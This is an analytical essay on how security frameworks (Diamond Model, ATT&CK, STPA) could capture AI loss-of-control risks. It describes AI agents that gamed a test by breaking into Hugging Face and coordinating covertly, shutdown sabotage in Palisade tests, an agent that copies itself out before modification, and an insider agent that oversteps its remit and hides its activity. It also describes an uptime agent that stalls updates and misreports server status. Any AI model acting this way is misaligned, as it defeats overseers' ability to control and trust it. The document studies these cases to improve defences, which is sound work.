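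thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that outsiders should not treat such a policy as a guarantee.

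OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Fortune (2025) reported that its new framework could allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, praises the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but criticises it for never stating how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. In August 2026, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again.

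There are good reasons to revise a threshold, because early ones were partly guesses. NIST also revises its documents, but it does not sell the systems it writes about. A developer usually concludes that a threshold is impractical when one of its own products is about to cross it, so it has a commercial interest in the revision.

A framework's effect depends on company discretion even when its text stays the same. Whether a model has reached one of OpenAI's tiers is ultimately a "holistic judgment", although the company says it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule it out. A safeguard that starts only when a company judges a model dangerous will not start if the company underestimates the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring that samples every token, the small pieces of text a model produces, when it trains its strongest models by reinforcement learning,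 which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Constantin reports that this monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Outside scrutiny has grown since then. In September OpenAI began voluntarily reporting worrying model behaviour under a scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, starting with six reports. In some, models hid mistakes from users or inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make these safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

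ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. This is the right question for loss of control, though OpenAI chose the evaluators itself. California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may examine OpenAI's conduct more independently than the reviewers the company chose.

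None of this helps the operator of the uptime agent much. The developers' policies govern how a company trains and releases a model, and the model behind the uptime agent could be far below every threshold. Ordinary customers can probably make most use of what developers publish about how their models tend to behave, since a business cannot easily measure this itself. The business would still have to work out what that information means for an agent with access to its own servers.

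### How likely is loss of control?

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report judged that AI systems at the time were not capable of this, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

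According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some consider them implausible, while others think they are likely or severe enough to need attention now. The experts disagree partly about how capable AI will become and partly about whether people would give a misaligned system enough power to cause catastrophic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would.

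Laboratory results have not settled this. Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and he argues that security guidance should treat such behaviour as a starting point rather than a remote possibility. But nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown in those runs, and when Palisade added that instruction, the figure fell to 7 in 100. That rate is still too high for a system that controls anything important, but disobeying an instruction in a short test falls far short of permanently escaping human control.

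The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the report and provides some evidence for each side. Few people would have expected a test to end with the agents breaking into another company. People did regain control, but OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, and the agents were not trying to stay free.

The probability of a permanent loss of control matters because precautions cost money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Someone who thinks such a loss is close to impossible would find that expensive for catching smaller incidents, while anyone who puts the chance at even 1% would find it cheap. Nobody can tell from an incident database which of the two is right.

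## What could be added to the frameworks, and would it work?

Researchers have proposed two ways to include misaligned behaviour in security work. The first treats the AI system as the attacker or as an insider. The second looks for ways people could lose control of a system, whatever the cause, without assuming an attacker.

### The AI system as attacker or insider

The fullest version of the attacker approach is the June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues, which presents two threat models, one for an agent that escapes and one for an agent that exceeds its remit inside an institution. They wrote it in twelve weeks, alongside other work, for an AI governance programme at Arcadia Impact. They interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers, open-source investigators and AI safety researchers, and promised not to name them.

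The escaping agent works in an AI developer's research systems. It learns that the developer may soon modify it or shut it down, quietly obtains extra computing power and copies itself to outside servers before anyone isolates it. Bollinger and colleagues accept that AI systems had not yet fully demonstrated the abilities this would require.

The insider agent does not need to escape to cause harm. In the study's example, a defence ministry gives an AI system control of its supply chain. The system pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies based on its own assessment of threats and buys things its commanders would not have chosen. When they question it, it gives reasons that satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding alone. Six months later, fighting breaks out and forward positions are short of supplies. Today's AI systems already have the abilities this would require, so Bollinger and colleagues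 recommend that early spending on detection prioritise insider agents. The uptime agent that keeps postponing the updates it schedules is a small example of an insider agent.

### What carries over from intrusion analysis

Both profiles use the Diamond Model, in which analysts describe an intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure (the machines and accounts the attacker works through) and victim. Bollinger and colleagues chose it because it focuses on what defenders can observe and still works when some of these four elements are unknown. The table applies it to the attack on Hugging Face and to the accidental uptime agent.

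| Part of the diamond | Attack on Hugging Face | Uptime agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | OpenAI's test agents | The operator's own agent |
| Capability | Finding flaws, breaking in, sharing out the work | Administrator rights that the operator granted |
| Infrastructure | A makeshift message board, stolen keys, outside storage | The operator's server |
| Victim | Hugging Face | The operator and its customers |

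The model fits the Hugging Face case well. The company could describe much of the attack before it knew who the adversary was, and investigators could see from the blank corner what they still had to find. The model fits the uptime agent poorly, because nearly every entry in the column leads back to the operator. Bollinger and colleagues see the same problem in their insider case, where nobody broke in, there may be no single event to investigate, and the organisation running the system is also the victim. The analyst can only judge whether the agent's behaviour still serves the institution.

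The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into phases, from reconnaissance to the final objective. Bollinger and colleagues consider it the least transferable of the three frameworks they examined, because an AI system may not go through the phases in order. That seems too pessimistic after the attack on Hugging Face, where the steps came in much the same order a human group would have followed. The criticism does hold for the insider agent, which has no break-in to divide into phases.

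ATT&CK falls in between. Its layout of tactics and techniques would suit an AI adversary, but its contents come from human intrusions. An authorised agent skips the first three tactics (reconnaissance, resource development and initial access) because its operator has already given it access. Bollinger and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with a new tactic, "Capability Concealment", for an agent that gives its overseers plausible explanations while hiding the extent of what it is doing. They argue that existing tactics for evading defences do not cover this, because the agent is hiding from its overseers rather than from the network.

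The name is unfortunate because it suggests that the agent hides its abilities, when it actually hides its activity. The idea is still useful. It would have covered the uptime agent that tells its administrator the server is fully up to date, which currently has an obvious place only in OWASP's Rogue Agents entry. But MITRE adds only behaviour observed in the real world to ATT&CK, so it would need a well-documented case before adding the tactic.

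Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026), in *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, present a comparable taxonomy that Google DeepMind has drawn up.

### Watching an authorised agent

Security tools often search for indicators of compromise, such as a known malicious file or a suspicious internet address, but an insider agent leaves none. Bollinger and colleagues propose looking instead for indicators of behaviour, meaning authorised actions that are out of proportion to the task or wrong for the circumstances.

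They express the idea with a formula from research on AI evaluation, *p(v | π, θ)*, which gives the probability of a behaviour *v* in circumstances *π* for a system with properties *θ*. A defender can observe the circumstances and see how the behaviour changes with them, but nobody can observe the properties, such as what the system is really optimising.

Suppose the scheduling agent postpones 5% of the updates that need no restart and 90% of those that do. Each postponement comes with a sensible reason, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. The difference between the two rates shows that the agent is avoiding restarts. But an alarm that compares the agent with its own past would miss this, because the agent has behaved this way since its first day. To choose the right comparison, the operator needs some idea of what might be going wrong.

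Three of the interviewees assessed which behaviours would reveal a rogue agent. They doubted that timing would help much, since an agent can limit its activity to office hours. They preferred to look at output, arguing that a human attacker does the minimum, while an agent may do far more than its task requires or apply the skill of a state intelligence service to a trivial aim. Three opinions are weak evidence for a detection method, and Bollinger and colleagues present it as a starting point. One of the three also pointed out that security operations centres do not record whether an attack involved AI, because that makes no difference to stopping it. The centres are therefore not collecting the evidence needed to test these signals.

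### The problem of missing context

Several interviewees doubted that analysts could apply frameworks for human attackers to AI systems without changing them. Two thought the frameworks would still be useful if analysts adapted them, but one experienced investigator called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful" and likened a rogue AI to an alien invasion. Human groups have budgets, bosses, legal worries and political loyalties. Even when a Russian-backed group is newly discovered, analysts can draw on decades of research into what such groups tend to want, but they have no comparable background on a rogue AI.

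Bollinger and colleagues reply that this describes the escaping agent much better than the insider. A logistics system in a defence ministry has stated objectives, known permissions and a chain of people it is supposed to serve. An investigator can start from these, as in an inquiry into a human insider.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the reply, with a qualification. METR's investigators explained it almost entirely from context: an impossible set of tasks, a paper the agents had read, and a guess about how the test was marked. But the investigators worked at OpenAI and could read the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face had none of this information and did not suspect a test. Plenty of context exists for a deployed agent, but whoever deployed the agent holds most of it.

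Bollinger and colleagues dated their study 23 June 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents took control of the company's package service, so their statement that nobody had confirmed a rogue incident is now out of date. July's events also provide a first rough test of the study's signals and threat models. The signal of skill out of proportion to the aim fits very well, since hundreds of agents mounted an elaborate break-in to learn how a test was scored. The two threat models fit less well. The agents got out, as in the escaping-agent model, but they did so while pursuing their assigned task and did not try to stay free.

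Bollinger and colleagues most hope to catch an escaping agent at the cloud provider running its model. They reason that the most capable models run at a small number of providers, so an agent built on such a model has to keep sending requests there. The July case is less encouraging about this approach. The provider was OpenAI itself, which could see the agents' activity better than anyone but still took nine days to connect them with the break-in.

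### Starting from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not include an adversary unless the analyst adds one. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed the theory behind it, and engineers use STPA in aviation, railways and car-making. It is a leading example of the system-theoretic analysis that the Five Eyes agencies recommend for AI agents. It assumes that accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if every part works as designed.

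The basic unit is the control loop. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, takes control actions to influence a process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller also has beliefs about how the process works, which engineers call its process model. If the process model is wrong, the controller can do harm even when it follows its procedures correctly.

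*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four stages, all of which can be applied to the uptime agent. In this version, the agent is responsible for the server's updates.

The analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes nobody involved would accept. For the operator, these might be the theft of customers' data and a long outage. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss if other conditions were bad enough. One hazard here is the server running software with a serious, publicly known flaw 14 days after a fix came out. Identifying this hazard already improves on the usual sorting of harm into confidentiality, integrity and availability, under which little or nothing was wrong on the day the agent stopped the updates. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint, which is that the server must never be in that state.

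Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which here has two loops. In the first, the operator sets the agent's goal and permissions, can suspend it, and receives its reports on uptime. In the second, the agent installs updates, restarts the server and reads the server's status. The drawing already shows a gap, because the operator can learn about updates only through the agent.

The third stage is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, which the table applies to the action "install an update and restart".

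| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | The agent leaves a serious flaw unfixed |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The agent restarts the server during a backup and ruins the copy |
| The controller takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent installs the fix after intruders have started using the flaw |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The agent installs the update but never restarts, so the old code keeps running |

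The last row describes the loophole that defeated the rule forcing every update through after 14 days. An analyst using STPA would probably find it by working down the list, without having to guess what trick the agent might try. This is the strongest argument for STPA, because the main weakness of access controls was that they prevent only harms somebody has already thought of.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains that a full description of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard it leads to. For the first row, the full description would be "the agent / does not / install an update / when a fix for a serious flaw has been out for 14 days / which leaves the server open to attack". The context is essential because leaving an update uninstalled for an hour is harmless.

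In the final stage, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The agent might leave the flaw unfixed for any of these reasons:

- Its goal rewards uptime and gives no weight to security.
- An attacker has planted an instruction in a file it reads.
- An out-of-date list tells it that no updates are waiting.
- The operator sees excellent uptime, concludes that all is well and never intervenes.

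A misaligned agent, a subverted one and an ordinary fault appear side by side, each tied to the same hazard. This partly joins cause and context, as Trend Micro wanted. The scenarios also suggest safeguards. A separate scanner that reports the running version directly to the operator would expose all four scenarios, though only changing the goal would remove the first.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

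Mylius applied STPA to an imagined AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to valuable code. He listed 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a reset that fails without anyone checking whether it worked. Others were organisational, as in a scenario where a security team notices a problem but delays shutting the system down because the company wants the work finished and the team lacks the authority to insist.

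OpenAI's staff made a comparable decision a year later when they let the test continue after the June alarm, though their reasons may have differed. An attack matrix has no row for defenders' decisions such as these.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. However, he compared his results with a published outline of a safety argument for the same scenario, which its writers did not intend to be complete, so the comparison favours STPA. A fairer trial would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA.

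*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts that connect features of AI with failures in a simple control loop. In one entry, the controller believes that a system optimises for X, but the developers' reward measures X′, and no test has separated the two. If X is a secure server that stays available and X′ is uptime, the entry describes the uptime agent exactly. Another entry covers an organisation that knows it should switch a system off but has come to depend on it. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and found it easy to apply.

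The most ambitious study is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It uses public documents to model a typical AI developer that lets a coding agent work on the company's own software, then analyses that model in three ways. One of these, STPA, identified eight hazards. The paper illustrates the method with one of them, a mismatch between a company's safeguards and what its AI model can do. This could lead to a loss if, for example, a command to stop the agent comes too late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning waits in a queue.

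This hazard closely matches OpenAI's later account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated its model. The match is encouraging but proves little, because the hazard is general enough to fit many accidents and the analysis did not indicate how likely the hazard was.

Carlucci and colleagues also checked whether developers' published policies describe a complete set of controls. The policies did not specify who held some important powers, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. They identified someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. The companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

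Their remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for risks that build up while everything works normally. For example, a company might grant its agents one exception after another, drop alarms that have never caught anything and give its reviewers more code to read. Each step seems reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of such exceptions, and the time between an alarm and a response. An ordinary company could do the same for its own agents.

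These three studies are less independent than they look. Fillingham worked on two of them, and both teams thank Mylius for his advice. None of the teams had access to a real company's operating data, and Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of their hazards occur in practice. The work shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and get sensible results, but no one has tested whether it would have prevented an accident in such a system.

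### STPA for security

STPA began as a safety method, and William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a security version, STPA-Sec, in 2013. Its steps are much the same, but the analyst also considers that someone might deliberately cause an unsafe control action. Young and Leveson wanted security teams to start with the functions they had to protect and list possible attackers later. Barrett and colleagues hold that the method works equally well for security losses. Mylius's study is already close to a security analysis, since the loss it examines is the theft of a company's code.

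Mylius notes that what safety engineers call a hazard, security teams tend to call a vulnerability. But a CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, while a hazard is a state of a whole system, including its operators. The uptime agent was hard to classify as a vulnerability because nobody could say which product was at fault. Under STPA-Sec, the unpatched server is a hazard whether the fault lies in the model, the software around it or the goal, so analysts can work that out later.

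### Where STPA runs out

An analyst can examine only the control structure they have drawn. Before July, a diagram of OpenAI's test would have shown the agents as separate, without the message board that connected them. A thorough analyst might have found the problem by asking what feedback would show that the isolation was holding. But the method does not guarantee this, and Barrett and colleagues left collusion between agents out of their analysis.

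The boundary of the diagram also matters. Carlucci and colleagues draw it around the developer and leave harm to society to a higher level of analysis. This keeps the work manageable, but like the security frameworks it focuses on the organisation itself, and Hugging Face would have been outside the diagram. An analyst can draw a wider boundary. Barrett and colleagues include human extinction among the losses an analysis could start from, so the method, unlike CVSS, sets no upper limit on the harm it can consider.

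Deception is a harder problem. STPA treats false feedback as one more way for control to fail, and the usual remedy is a second source of information that the agent cannot alter, like the scanner. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system with its own aims might manipulate the information it sends to its controllers. If it can also influence the second source, or behaves well only when somebody is checking, the diagram will still show a control that no longer works. FRAM handles deception even less well. Carlucci and colleagues explain that it assumes people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid monitoring is outside its scope.

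Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for a system far more capable than its controllers. They suggest that if no effective control is possible, trying to draw the control structure might at least reveal this and give the developer a reason not to build the system. That depends on the developer admitting that the attempt has failed.

The other limit is labour. Mylius's model has at least 24 control actions, and asking four questions about each makes at least 96 questions before the analyst starts looking for causes. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half their hours, that is about five months of one person's work, which is little for a large technology company but a lot for a small business with one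 server. Language models can help by suggesting scenarios, as they did for Carlucci and colleagues, who caution that this can skew which dangers an analyst considers. Results also vary with the analyst, since two careful people may draw different diagrams of the same system.

### The two proposals compared

The table sets the proposals against the four senses of "capture".

| Sense of "capture" | AI system as attacker or insider | STPA |
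|---|---|---|
| Naming | Gives shared terms such as Capability Concealment, but mainly for agents that hide or attack | Describes the uptime agent precisely, in words that apply to one system |
| Recording | Fits the reports that security teams already write | No shared record, though a sister method examines accidents afterwards |
| Ranking | Rates how useful and practical each warning sign is, not how much harm it signals | Links each unsafe action to a loss, but gives no likelihood |
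| Safeguarding | Mostly detection | Constraints on the system and requirements for feedback |

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), the sister method in the second row, uses the same diagrams. Mylius mentions CAST studies of the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Boeing 737 Max. An inquiry into the AWS outage could use CAST to record the loose permissions and the agent's decision as joint causes.

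Neither proposal would let analysts rank these risks reliably, for a similar reason. Carlucci and colleagues describe how analysts quantify ordinary cyber risk by breaking an attack into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. The steps come from ATT&CK, and the estimates come from years of intrusions. Analysts have no equivalent of either for loss of control. The first proposal, a taxonomy of AI techniques, could supply the steps, but the probabilities would still be guesses, and errors in them multiply when they are combined. If a disaster requires four independent steps with a 10% chance each, its probability is 1 in 10,000. If the true chance of each step is 30%, the probability is about 1 in 120, which is 81 times higher.

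The proposals also suit different users. Hugging Face could not have drawn a control structure for agents it did not know existed, so a company in its position needs descriptions of how hostile agents behave. An operator knows its own agent's goal, permissions and supervisors, which STPA requires.

### Would wider catalogues still be usable?

Security teams have good reason to resist additions. An ATT&CK technique is useful because a defender can write a rule to detect it. If the matrix filled up with vague entries such as "pursues the wrong goal", teams would have more to read without being able to act on it. The term "loss of control" already has this problem. One specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed called it "poorly defined to date", and they note that it can describe both a chatbot that gets round a restriction and a superintelligent system that resists shutdown.

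The objection justifies rejecting vague entries, but not every entry about misaligned behaviour has to be vague. Capability Concealment is vague if an analyst has to decide whether an agent meant to mislead, but defining it as any case where an agent's report conflicts with an independent record of its actions makes it precise. Two analysts would agree that the uptime agent qualifies, because it says that the server is up to date while the scanner shows last month's version. This definition would also cover honest mistakes, but a defender needs to know about those too.

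Other candidates would fail such a test. Bollinger and colleagues' signal, that an agent does far more than its task requires, depends on someone's view of what the task required, and a conscientious agent might trigger it every day. It could reasonably prompt an investigation, but it would be a poor entry in a matrix. MITRE could also keep entries about unprompted behaviour in a separate catalogue, as it did with ATLAS and ATT&CK, so that people hunting for intruders would not have to read past them.

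STPA avoids the problem because its output is a list of statements about one server or one company, which is precise but of little use to anybody else. Barrett and colleagues suggest that practitioners could share tables of common scenarios, and Mylius proposes ready-made parts that several companies could reuse. Those tables would face the same test as a new ATT&CK entry. An outsider could check a statement such as "the operator hears about updates only from the agent that installs them", but "the controller's understanding of the process is inadequate" is true of almost every accident.
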